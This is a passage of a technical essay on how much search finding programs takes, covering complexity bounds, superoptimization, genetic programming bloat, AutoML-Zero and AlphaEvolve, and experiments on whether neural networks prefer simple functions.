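For the silent lock, the first term on the right is 40 bits. Ignoring the logarithmic term, a 20-bit hint can at best reduce a trillion tries to about a million. Some hints, such as the name of the lock's maker, take bits to state but don't shorten the search.

A combination of 40 ones looks like an exception, because a few bits are enough to describe it and the lock then opens on the first try. The law excludes such cases by requiring the solution to be as complex as the search space, meaning that describing it takes as many bits as picking out one candidate. If the rest of the program also takes few bits to describe, the law can be written in terms of $K(s)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of a target sequence $s$ of length $N$:

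$$K(\text{structure}) + \log_2(\text{tries}) \;\ge\; \frac{\log_2(d-1)}{\log_2 d}\,K(s) - O(\log N).$$

The fraction is 0.995 when $d$ is 54. With no structure supplied, the number of tries approaches $2^{K(s)}$, the same as for Levin search if the program's running time is ignored.

The law covers only the worst case for methods that use nothing but the score, and the score may indicate only whether a candidate reproduces the whole target exactly. The law also requires a single solution before and after the rewriting, and the rewriting must be moderate in size and preserve the scores and the pattern of coupling. It is an open question whether the law holds when a rewriting produces more than one solution.

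Earlier theorems support a similar conclusion but concern averages or proportions. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible scoring functions. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that this holds for a finite set of functions exactly when all of them are equally likely and shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set. They add that practical problems are unlikely to meet the shuffling condition. Silva's law depends on the complexity of the particular target rather than on an average over problems.

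*The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves that, for a fixed problem, at most a fraction $2^{-b}$ of all search strategies gain $b$ bits or more over blind search. Fewer than one in a million strategies gain 20 bits or more, so whoever picks one of them has already supplied information about the problem. When a learning algorithm does far better than blind search, some of the credit therefore belongs to the people who chose it.

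### What gradients and inference change

Gradient descent falls outside the law because it uses the slopes as well as the score. Computing the slopes takes only a few times as much computation as computing one score. A method that uses only scores could estimate the same slopes by changing each weight slightly in turn, but for a model with 175 billion weights this would take about 175 billion extra scores. One gradient therefore saves at most about 37 bits of search per step, which is a lot in practice but very little compared with a blind search over thousands of bits.

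Most of the advantage must therefore come from the problem. If each small improvement lowers the loss a little, the gradient gives a direction to move in. If the loss stays the same until 30 parts are right together, as with the silent lock, the gradient is zero and gives no direction. When gradient descent succeeds on a task, that is evidence that partial progress lowers the loss there, although it doesn't show that the solution is short.

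A method can also avoid the law by working out part of the answer from the data. In the three-field example above, the last output is 3. Subtracting it from $2^3$ gives 5, which is 101 in binary, and those digits are the three fields. The same subtraction recovers all 30 fields when $\kappa$ is 30, while a search by score would take 537 million tries. The method works only because the solver knows how the program was built.

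Silva also analyses a more general method, backward propagation. It starts from the output and works back through a given sequence of operations, identifying the earlier operations that could have supplied each value. This produces a limited set of candidate wirings, and the method uses the score only to choose among them.

Such a method can find only the programs it can construct. If its choices amount to 20 bits and the frame could produce $2^{50}$ different outputs, it covers at most one output in a billion. Silva proves that when enough of the wiring is free, backward propagation misses almost all the sequences a frame can produce. If one-way functions exist, every other polynomial-time method also misses some of them.

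The theorem on backward propagation weights all of a frame's outputs equally, though most of them may interest nobody. It is still an open question whether the method also misses most of the targets with short descriptions. A fast method with poor overall coverage could still do well on the problems people care about.

### Accepting complicated solutions can make search cheaper

The lower bound for coupled fields has the number of improving settings, $m$, in its denominator, so the search needs fewer tries when there are more solutions. A process that stops at any working solution can therefore finish sooner than one that must find the simplest.

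Suppose, for illustration, that exactly one 30-bit program solves a problem, and a searcher tries random 60-bit strings. The machine ignores any bits left over after a program ends, so all $2^{30}$ strings that begin with this program work. Suppose also that $2^{35}$ strings work in total when longer programs are counted. There are $2^{60}$ strings, so the searcher succeeds after about $2^{25}$ tries, or 34 million. If only the short program counted, the search would take about $2^{30}$ tries, or a billion.

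Longer programs make up 31 out of 32 successes. The short program is still the most likely single result, because each try has a one in $2^{30}$ chance of finding it, compared with one in $2^{60}$ for any particular program that uses all 60 bits. But there are so many longer solutions that the search nearly always finds one of them first.

If the machine could hold only 30 bits, the searcher would have to find the short program, which takes about $2^{29}$ tries on average without repeats, 16 times as many as before. In this example, the memory limit leads to a simpler solution but a longer search. The longer programs, though they are quicker to find, need more examples for the same guarantee of generalising.

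How much a searcher gains from complicated solutions depends on what counts as a solution. Silva notes that if every solution must produce exactly the same sequence $s$, there are at most about $2^{L-K(s)}$ solutions of $L$ bits, up to a factor that grows modestly with the length of the sequence. A sequence with very many long programs must therefore also have a short one, so the longer programs cannot bring the search far below $2^{K(s)}$ tries.

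The search can be much shorter only if the standard is looser, so that programs that compute different things all score well enough. An enormous number of rules may be right on 95% of cases, even if only one short program is always right. Evolution and training usually apply a looser standard of this kind, since an animal only has to survive and a model only has to predict well.

### What an estimate needs besides length

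If we know only that an algorithm of $L$ bits exists, we can set an upper limit on the number of blind tries, but little more. A useful estimate also requires knowing what proportion of candidates would be acceptable, whether partial progress improves the score, and how many parts must change together at each step. It must also account for the structure the search starts with, which for a language model includes the human text it learns from. To convert tries into total computation, we also need to know how much computation it takes to score each candidate and choose the next.

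Theory rarely supplies these quantities for a real problem. Silva proves that deciding whether the coupling width reaches a given size is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder. In the example with 30 fields and a width of 10, checking every set of ten fields and every setting of them could take 1.8 trillion evaluations, while finding the program takes about 1,536. The width also depends on how the task is scored, and can be much larger when a test marks only the final answer than when it marks each step. For most real problems, the best evidence about these quantities therefore comes from searches that people have already run.

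## Recorded searches over programs

A search that tries every program in order of length is the easiest to interpret, because the first program that works is also the shortest. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a tool that does this for machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. Given a piece of code, the tool generates every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it finds one that does the same job as the original.

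### The shortest machine code

One example is a function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A compiler produced nine instructions for it on the Motorola 68020 processor, and clever programmers could manage with six. The search found a four-instruction program with no comparisons, which is much harder to follow than the longer ones people write. The first instruction doubles the number, which pushes its sign into the carry flag, a one-bit store for overflow. The second subtracts a spare register and the carry from that same register, leaving −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise. The third negates the doubled number, which sets the carry flag unless the number was zero. The fourth doubles the spare register and adds the carry, which gives the answer.

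The first version of the tool compared programs by their exact logical formulas. It checked about 40 a second, which limited it to programs of three instructions. Running each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs raised the rate to 50,000 a second, since nearly every wrong program failed on the first or second input. Programs of 12 instructions then took several hours on a 16-megahertz machine. At that rate, the tool could test 900 million candidates in five hours, which covers all 12-instruction programs only if fewer than six choices remain for each instruction. Massalin limited the choices by searching a subset of the instructions and skipping any sequence that contained a part with a known shorter equivalent.

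A program is guaranteed to be the shortest only among those built from the chosen instructions. The guarantee also depends on a check by hand because, as *Superoptimizer* (Cox 2008) points out, a program can pass the trial inputs and still be wrong on others. Massalin had never found a program that failed in this way. The longest result, 18 instructions that convert eight decimal digits to binary, combines the results of three separate searches, so there may be a shorter program for the whole task. The shortest length also depends on the processor. The sign function takes three instructions on Intel's 8086, while every program that Massalin retried on a Western Electric chip came out longer, partly because the chip had no instruction for adding with a carry.

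### Ten minutes for each of 3,914 sequences

Silva's search engine, OMNIS, does not guarantee that the programs it finds are minimal, but it attempts a much wider range of problems. Its 3,914 candidate sequences came from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, from simple arithmetic procedures and from cellular automata such as Rule 30. The engine had 600 seconds for each sequence on one Apple computer. It was given at most about three quarters of the terms, and the rest were hidden. A sequence counted as recovered if the best program was shorter than the visible data and a vote among the programs that fitted that data, weighted towards the shortest, predicted every hidden term.

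| | Predicted all hidden terms | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter than the visible data | 2,383 | 17 |
| Not shorter | 27 | 1,487 |

The 2,383 successes are 61% of the candidates, but they cover only 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences, or 29%, because many automaton rules produce the same output. The 256 simplest rules give only 35 different sequences, of which the engine recovered 29. Among 2,187 rules with three colours, it succeeded on 1,683, which produce 180 distinct sequences, about nine rules for each. The other 504 rules produce 486 sequences, almost one per rule. A rule picked at random is therefore much more likely to give an output with a short, findable program than a sequence picked at random from the distinct outputs is to have one.

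The 27 programs that predicted without compressing failed the length test because their data were short. One of them computes whether each whole number has an odd or even number of divisors, and it missed by 0.45 bits. When the same 104 terms kept more of their detail, a 97.7-bit program passed. Among the 1,487 outright failures, searches on the integer sequences often reproduced 30% to 70% of the visible terms before time ran out, whereas searches on chaotic automata almost never got partway. Failure did not always mean that a sequence was complicated, since two of the six sequences missed among the simplest automata were simple.

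Few of the successes were due to luck. Silva shuffled the terms of 321 sequences and ran the engine on them again. It accepted none of the 201 that were properly disordered after shuffling, and six of the other 120, all of them nearly constant or strongly biased. No success came after 587 seconds, and only six failures ended between the last successes and the time limit. We would expect this if the computation needed rises exponentially with coupling width, but the timing is weaker evidence than the shuffling test because the engine's internal deadlines also affect it.

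People supplied the engine with 18 basic operations, a few fixed program forms and nine search strategies, which Silva developed on 14 sequences, including Rule 30. The engine carried nothing over from one sequence to the next. After its first full match, it kept looking for a shorter program for at least ten seconds.

### Bloat

Genetic programming evolves a population of programs, usually trees of operations, and creates new programs by mutation or by swapping branches between parents. The programs tend to grow without getting better, which researchers call bloat. Langdon and Poli, in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, explain that once a population has a good solution, the search mostly finds other programs with the same score. Far more long programs than short ones behave in a given way, as in the earlier 60-bit example, so a search that ignores length drifts towards the long ones.

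*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) recorded how much larger than necessary evolved programs can become. The task had six inputs, two of which selected one of the other four as the output. The search kept a population of 500 programs, built only from the logical operations AND, OR, NAND and NOR, and made new ones by swapping branches between them. In a typical run, every program in the population solved the task by generation 312, after the search had produced about 156,000 programs. At generation 400, one correct program had 15,495 operations and inputs, of which 111 affected the answer. A person can write a correct program with 25, using the same four operations, so even the part that affected the answer was more than four times as long as necessary.

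The useless code sits in branches that cannot affect the result. For instance, if one side of an AND is always 0, the other side doesn't matter. Such branches also protect a program, because a random swap will probably land in one of them and do no harm. Over 500 generations after the population had solved the task, 99.6% of offspring differed from their parents only in protected code. The offspring that lost ability came mostly from smaller parents. By removing them, selection kept raising the average size even though every surviving program already had a perfect score.

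Langdon argues that the growth eventually stops. In very large programs, swaps almost never hit the working code, so they leave selection with almost no worse programs to remove, and size drifts up and down. The rough limit is the population size times the length of the working code, about 250,000 here. By that estimate, ten runs with populations of 50 should have levelled off near 25,000. Over 100,000 generations their typical average size was 42,507, although individual programs reached as many as 115 million. The result agrees only loosely with the estimate, and only two of the ten populations solved the task.

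Bloat adds complexity only to a program's implementation. Deleting the dead branches doesn't change any answer, and the amount of data needed to trust the program depends on its length after they are gone. Excess in the working code is harder to remove, because removing it requires some understanding of what the code does.

### A small reward for lightness

The same thing happens with physical designs. Funes evolved Lego structures, including crane arms that had to reach as far as possible, and people often remarked that the results contained bricks with no apparent purpose. The score did not depend on the number of bricks. Funes considers the spare bricks useful because designs with different numbers of bricks give the search more combinations to try.

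In a new run, Funes added a reward for lightness, inversely proportional to the number of bricks and a thousand times smaller than the reward for reach. Two arms of the same length then scored 24.0029 and 24.0040, which implies that the lighter arm had roughly a quarter fewer bricks. Such a small bonus hardly affects which designs reproduce, so the search still explores heavy designs. It mainly decides the final choice between two cranes with the same reach. A much larger bonus might have led the search to sacrifice reach for lightness.

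The lighter crane kept a tall column that looks unnecessary but is a counterweight the arm needs to carry its load. It is therefore risky to judge by eye which parts of an evolved design are redundant. The comparison is a single example, and nobody showed that the lighter crane was the lightest possible. It suggests, though, that a process that does not favour simplicity can return noticeably simpler results for a very small change in the score.

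### Rules that work without a tidy mechanism

Bloated programs and cranes at least have a working core, but Stephen Wolfram has evolved systems in which it is hard to identify one. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* uses three-colour cellular automata whose rules are tables with 26 free entries, which gives about 2.5 trillion possible rules. A rule's score is the number of steps that a pattern grown from one cell lasts before dying out. The search starts from a rule that kills every pattern at once. It repeatedly changes one entry at random and keeps the change unless the pattern dies sooner or never dies. Separate runs reached lifetimes of 107, 162 and 723 steps.

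All these rules are the same length, so none can bloat, though some entries may go unused. One evolved rule used only 18 of its 26 entries, so 6,561 different rules produce exactly the same pattern. The complexity is in the patterns, many of which look irregular and then happen to die out.

For smaller families of rules, exhaustive search can show whether evolution missed a simpler solution. In a family of 524,288 two-colour rules, 77,624 give patterns that eventually die out, but only 77 of these patterns are distinct, and random mutation can reach all but two. In a family of about two billion rules, the longest lifetime is 308 steps. Since the search covered every rule, the Wolfram Institute essay infers that complex patterns are necessary for lifetimes above 100 steps in that family. If so, the complexity would come from the task, and even a perfect search would have found it.

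A second experiment had the opposite result. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram used a grid in which each cell follows one of two rules, and searched for a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps. A person can build a solution by placing a single cell of the second rule in the right spot. A few runs of random mutation found simple solutions, but most found complicated arrangements with no identifiable mechanism. The number of solutions of each kind probably explains this result too, since there are relatively few places to put a single cell and a vast number of messy arrangements that also last 50 steps.

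"Tidy" is a judgement by eye here, and surviving for a fixed number of steps is an unusual goal. Still, the two experiments together show that without an exhaustive search or a solution built by hand, an observer could not tell whether the task required an evolved system's complexity.

### Searches for learning algorithms

Searching for a short algorithm for intelligence would mean searching over learning algorithms, and a few teams have done this on a small scale. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started from empty programs and 65 operations at the level of school mathematics. The operations did not include derivatives, so any gradient-based training method had to evolve.

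The first experiment measured how rare workable algorithms are by generating programs at random. For fitting a straight-line relationship, one program in ten million did at least as well as a hand-written learner. This search used only the necessary operations and fixed the program's length to that of a known solution, so the proportion in the full space would be much lower. For some other easy tasks, the figure was as low as one in a trillion. Evolution was about five times as efficient as random search on the straight-line task. Its advantage grew as the tasks got harder, and random search found nothing on curved relationships.

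Evolution solved the curved tasks, and the kind of solution depended on the data. When programs were scored on a single task, the evolved program had the correct weights written into it. When they were scored on many tasks, up to 100 in some runs, each needing different weights, evolution produced a 14-instruction program that trained a small neural network by gradient descent. No single set of weights fit every task, so only programs that could learn scored well. The program's length was again fixed in advance, so evolution could not have produced a longer version.

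For a more open search on small images, the team let program length vary and ran 10,000 processes for about five days. At their stated speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second per process, that is between 9 and 43 trillion candidates, many of them duplicates that the system recognised and did not score again. The best algorithm classified 84.1% of test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a simple two-layer network. Real and colleagues made deleting an instruction twice as likely as adding one to discourage programs from growing, but they still had to remove redundant instructions before they could read the result. Some expressions worked only because their values happened to match a good setting on the training tasks.

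Further runs, starting from the working network, tested the effect of limiting data and training time. With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a step that adds random noise, which helps to prevent memorising, while none of 30 did so with 800. With little training time, all 30 runs evolved a step size that shrinks during training, compared with 3 of 30 with more time. Tighter limits therefore led evolution to add a component. There is no sign that the limits made the programs simpler, though nobody measured whether they became longer overall.

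People still supplied the loop over the examples, single instructions for multiplying whole matrices, and the division of each program into parts for setting up, predicting and learning. Deeper networks were hard to find because the language had no loops of its own, so evolution would have had to discover each layer separately.

DeepMind has searched for a different kind of rule, the one that turns a reinforcement learning agent's experience into changes to its weights. Such an agent learns by trial and reward, and people normally write this rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule learned from toy problems. Agents trained with it played Atari games at a non-trivial level. A much larger version appeared in Nature in 2025. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), it can match or beat rules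 designed by people on Atari games and on two other sets of games.

The later rule is itself a neural network. Many agents learn with it in parallel, and gradient updates then adjust its weights so that agents trained with it do better. Scoring each candidate takes a lot of computation, because the score depends on how well other systems learn. *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure at less than a hundredth of the scale, gives the original's scale as about 600 million steps of play for each of 57 games, or 34.2 billion in all.

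The project's web page, *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), reports that some of the rule's internal predictions identify upcoming events, such as large rewards, which partly explains how the rule works. Because people had fixed the network's design beforehand, the search never compared a short rule with a long one. Its success shows that gradients can improve a learning rule, but not whether a few lines of code would have done as well.

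### Program search guided by language models

Language models have changed how searches vary programs. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, shows a model some of the best programs so far and asks for improvements, then runs and scores the new programs. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved 10 to 20 lines of code and used millions of samples from a model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that thousands of samples are enough for programs of up to hundreds of lines. The reduction in computation is smaller than the drop in samples suggests, because testing one program can take 100 hours of computing.

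The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It took two searches. In the first, Google DeepMind (2025) gave AlphaEvolve a minimal code skeleton, which AlphaEvolve developed over 15 mutations into a gradient-based search program. In the second, that program found the multiplication method. This does not prove that 48 is the minimum. AlphaEvolve can optionally reward simplicity by having a language model grade how simple each program is.

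People provide the test and a starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. The language model adds far more structure because it has learned from a great deal of human-written code. It proposes edits that a programmer might make, whereas a random mutation usually breaks a program or does nothing.

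Several teams have since built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and it beat two open rivals with the same budget on 6 of 9 problems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed records, covering 121 runs of four other systems and 10,672 distinct programs. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting one. On programming contests, where the starting programs were already large, length hardly changed. The programs grew far less than Langdon's trees, though these runs lasted only 100 rounds.

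Much of the search was repetitive. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from partway through runs and tuned only their numbers, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. On the mathematical tasks, the number of rounds can therefore greatly exceed the amount of search needed once the right structure had appeared.

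They also returned to 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The typical replay produced a different program that reached 76% of the original's score. Many programs are evidently good enough for these tasks, and it is partly chance which one a run returns. A high score can also mislead. Two of the four systems overfitted at least 30% of their contest problems, meaning that they improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones.

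### How far the counts reach

AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of candidates where AutoML-Zero needed trillions, and people supplied it with much more structure. The conservation law would suggest that more structure goes with less search, but this comparison doesn't test the law, because the two systems solved different problems and nobody has measured in bits how much a language model contributes to a search. Some newer records don't count candidates. For its 3-SAT algorithm, Anthropic reported a number of output tokens, and there is no obvious way to convert that into a number of tries.

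The exact counts that exist each apply to one problem in one language. AutoML-Zero's figure of one in ten million would be far smaller in a language that had to build matrix multiplication from single additions, just as Massalin's programs were longer on a chip that lacked the right instruction. Successful searches are also more likely to be published. Silva's list of failures is unusual, and the success rate would be unknown without it.

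The largest gap is in scale. Exhaustive search was guaranteed to find the shortest program up to about 12 instructions, and the longest program that Silva's engine recovered was 117 bits. Nielsen's thousand lines of code would take at least 10,000 bits, far beyond anything these records cover.

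## Experiments on whether neural networks prefer simple functions

A neural network has too many possible weight settings to test every one, but researchers can draw settings at random and record which function each computes. Because this involves no training, any preference for simple functions must come from how the network maps weights to functions.

### Drawing weights at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a column of 128 zeros and ones. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and the network can produce almost all of them.

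If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. In the experiment, some functions came up again and again. The frequencies fitted a simple rule with no adjustable numbers, in which the function ranked $r$ has probability

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

By this rule, the most common function turns up about once in 89 draws and the rarest about once in $3 \times 10^{40}$, a range of about 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of ten billion draws can confirm the rule over only the first ten or so of these, so the rest is extrapolated.

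To measure complexity, the team used a method from the Lempel-Ziv family of compression algorithms. It reads the 128 digits in a fixed order and counts how many new patterns it meets, so a column of zeros scores low and a jumbled column scores high. All the common functions had low complexity. This fits an upper limit from information theory,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ is the measured complexity of the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

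The limit holds because at most a thousand functions can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more. Anyone who knows the network can list those functions and identify one by its place in the list, which takes about 10 bits. A common function therefore has a short description, as long as the network itself is easy to describe. The argument doesn't prove that any function is common, which is why the experiment was needed.

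Simple functions are also rare, since the number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, asked whether the preference for simple functions outweighs their rarity. They used the same 128-row task and a ten-layer network whose units apply the tanh function, which squashes their totals into the range from −1 to 1. With tanh units, the experimenter can weaken the preference for simplicity by drawing the weights from a wider range.

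When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the two effects nearly cancelled, and a draw was about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. The preference for simplicity was just strong enough to keep complex functions from dominating by number, as long programs did in the earlier 60-bit example, where they made up nearly all the successes. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions dominated the draws because there were so many more of them.

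The difference also appeared in training. The team trained each network on 64 of the 128 rows and tested it on the other 64. There are $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training rows perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. When the true function was simple, the network with the narrow range did well and the one with the wide range did significantly worse. Both did badly on very complex functions. On the three functions the team examined closely, the first network typically learned a function simpler than the true one, and the second learned a more complex one.

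Mingard and colleagues also limited complexity directly by discarding every solution above a cap. When the cap was below the true function's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training rows. All of them predicted best when the cap equalled the true function's complexity. As the cap rose further, the random learner's errors increased steadily, while those of the narrow-range network hardly changed. A resource limit like this therefore makes much more difference to a process with no preference for simple functions than to one that already prefers them.

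Larger networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs showed the same pattern, with wider weight ranges and more layers leading to worse predictions. The team could not calculate the probabilities of individual functions for these networks, so the explanation relies on their resemblance to the small case.

### Architecture or gradient descent

Random draws of weights show what a network's architecture favours, but gradient descent might favour something else. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by training between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starting weights. They stopped training each copy as soon as it classified every training example correctly, then recorded how it labelled a set of test examples. They compared how often each labelling occurred with an estimate of how often random weights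 that fit the training examples would produce it. The estimate uses an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two sets of frequencies agreed closely for several kinds of network, on images, film reviews and radar data. Among the functions that fit the training examples, the estimated probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the same tiny group of likely functions dominated both sets. The training method and the number of examples per step made small but measurable differences. All the tasks were yes-or-no classifications.

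A more direct test replaces gradient descent with guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a set fits the training examples. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes two such experiments with conflicting results. Chiang and co-authors found that guess-and-check predicted new cases about as well as gradient descent, and that wider networks did better under guess-and-check. Peleg and Hein then pointed to confounding factors in that experiment. In their own tests, guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent. Extra width improved results only with gradient descent, while extra depth worsened them with both methods.

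On this evidence, the architecture accounts for much of the preference for simple functions, and gradient descent sometimes adds to it. Mingard and colleagues (2025) expect gradient descent to matter more in large systems. They suggest that it lets networks learn useful features of the data, and that preferences that come from the training method have probably contributed much to recent progress in models such as GPT-4.

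Guess-and-check searches weights blindly, so it also shows how much search the preference for simplicity saves. If the upper limit on probability is nearly reached and $a$ is 1, hitting one particular function of complexity $K$ takes about $2^K$ draws, which is no better than blind search over programs. The preference lets random draws find simple functions quickly but doesn't reduce the number of draws needed for complex ones. Gradient descent reaches functions that random draws would practically never hit, so it mainly speeds up the search.

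The number of draws that guess-and-check would need also limits how often the result is wrong. Valle Pérez and colleagues derive a bound from a theorem by David McAllester. Let $P$ be the probability that random weights fit all $m$ training examples, and $\delta$ the accepted risk that the bound fails. The average error $\varepsilon$ of the networks that fit then satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(2m/\delta)}{m-1}.$$

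Suppose one draw in $2^{100}$ fits all 1,000 examples. Then, with 99% confidence, the average error is at most about 8%. The earlier Occam bound gives 7.4% for a 100-bit program with the same number of examples.

The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula for the bound, so a network with a million weights can have as strong a guarantee as a 100-bit program if a large enough share of its weight settings fit the data. This partly explains how image classifiers can learn from far fewer examples than their storage size would suggest. However, the bound holds for networks drawn at random from those that fit the data. It covers trained networks only if gradient descent samples from the networks that fit in roughly the same way.

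### Architectures without the preference

Not every network prefers simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to networks with two inputs and plotted each network's output over a square grid as a grey-scale picture. They measured complexity mainly by frequency, meaning how rapidly the picture alternates between light and dark. Two other measures, one based on Lempel-Ziv compression, gave closely related results.

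The most common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. Almost every random network of ReLUs produced a smooth, simple picture, whatever its depth and however large its weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, the pictures became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Two standard components of modern networks reduced complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, removed the effect of large weights, and residual connections, which let signals skip a layer, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying signals together, as language models do in their attention layers, increased complexity. The number of units per layer made no difference.

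The team also built a network with no preference among frequencies, whose random pictures looked like static. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but the trained network was practically useless at predicting new cases. Gradient descent evidently did not supply enough of a preference to make up for the one the network lacked.

The complexity of the function a network computed with random weights correlated strongly with the complexity of the function it learned. For some tasks, such as arithmetic with remainders, a network that favoured complex functions did better. Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture favours a particular level of complexity, and that the popular ones favour a low level, which often suits real data. They also note that researchers selected these architectures because they worked. Part of the search for a good kind of simplicity therefore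 happened before any training run.

### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay gives training a further push, towards small weights, and usually improves predictions on new data. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a connection between small weights and short programs. The theorem concerns looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can use as much memory as they need. Their weights must be whole multiples of some fixed step $\delta$, up to a fixed maximum size. For any function $f$ that a program can compute on every input, the theorem states that

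$$\min_{\theta} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights of a network that computes $f$, and $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$. $\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power $p$. With $p = 2$, this is the sum of squares that standard weight decay penalises. If every nonzero weight has the smallest allowed size, $\delta$, the left-hand side equals the number of nonzero weights.

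For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as functions become more complex, so the formula may be far off for any particular function.

The logarithm comes from specifying the positions of the nonzero weights. Each weight has only a few allowed values, so recording its value takes only a few bits, but recording which of $n$ positions it refers to takes $\log_2 n$ bits. A program can therefore describe a network with $n$ nonzero weights in roughly $n \log_2 n$ bits, so small weights imply a short program. For the converse, Musat constructs a network that stores any given program in the pattern of its nonzero weights and runs it.

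The theorem describes the best possible network and leaves open whether training finds it. Chaitin's argument implies that no training procedure could always find it. A procedure that always found the smallest weights would give a computable estimate of Kolmogorov complexity accurate enough to produce the same contradiction. The strength of the weight decay also has to match the complexity of the task, which nobody knows in advance.

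Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the looping network with the smallest weights could be extremely slow. Most networks in use do not loop, although a language model that writes out intermediate steps has a similar ability. For networks that don't loop, Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates weight size to circuit size. The kind of simplicity that small weights favour therefore depends on whether the network can reuse its parts.

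The theorem also doesn't explain the experiments with random weights. Musat considers looped networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. As the networks grow, either almost none of them have weights that are small in total, or almost all of them never produce any output.

In 2024, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir studied the task of learning a language whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A small network that reads one symbol at a time can solve this task perfectly by counting. They found that this correct network was not an optimum of the standard training loss, even with penalties on the size of the weights. It became an optimum when they replaced those penalties with a description length, the number of bits needed to write down the network.

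A penalty on the size of weights can differ from a count of the bits needed to describe them. Ten weights of 0.1 can add up to the same signal as one weight of 1, but the sum of their squares is only a tenth as large. Standard weight decay therefore favours the ten small weights, although they usually take more bits to write down. This doesn't contradict Musat's theorem, which concerns very complex functions and a well-chosen penalty, but it shows that the theorem can't be relied on for a small task with the usual penalties.

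Description length is hard to use in training because it changes in jumps, which leaves gradient descent with no slope to follow. Musat reports that in 2026 Shaw and colleagues proposed a training objective for finding transformers (the networks behind language models) with a low description length.

### How much data there is to explain

A short description of the network is only half of what a good compressor needs, because the network also has to predict the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the two costs together. If $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, and $c$ the average number of bits needed to correct its prediction for one example, the total for $N$ examples is

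$$L + Nc.$$

A simple, inaccurate rule has a small $L$ and a large $c$. As $N$ grows, the cost of the corrections takes over, and a more complex and accurate rule becomes the better choice. The totals for two rules are equal at

$$N = \frac{L_2 - L_1}{c_1 - c_2}.$$

For example, a rule that is right 75% of the time needs about 0.81 bits of correction per example. A perfect rule that takes 4,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total description after about 4,900 examples.

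Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch rules at the training set size this formula predicts. The networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one version, the digit's colour indicated the right answer 75% of the time, and its shape always did. The networks relied on colour when trained on few images and switched to shape when trained on more.

In another version, shape indicated the correct answer only 85% of the time. Colour always determined the answer, but its meaning was reversed in half the images, and only a pattern of dots at the edge showed which meaning applied. To use colour, a network had to memorise 100 such patterns. The networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data, but switched to colour and the memorised patterns when given more. More data thus led them away from the rule most people would consider right, to one that would have failed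 on images with unfamiliar patterns.

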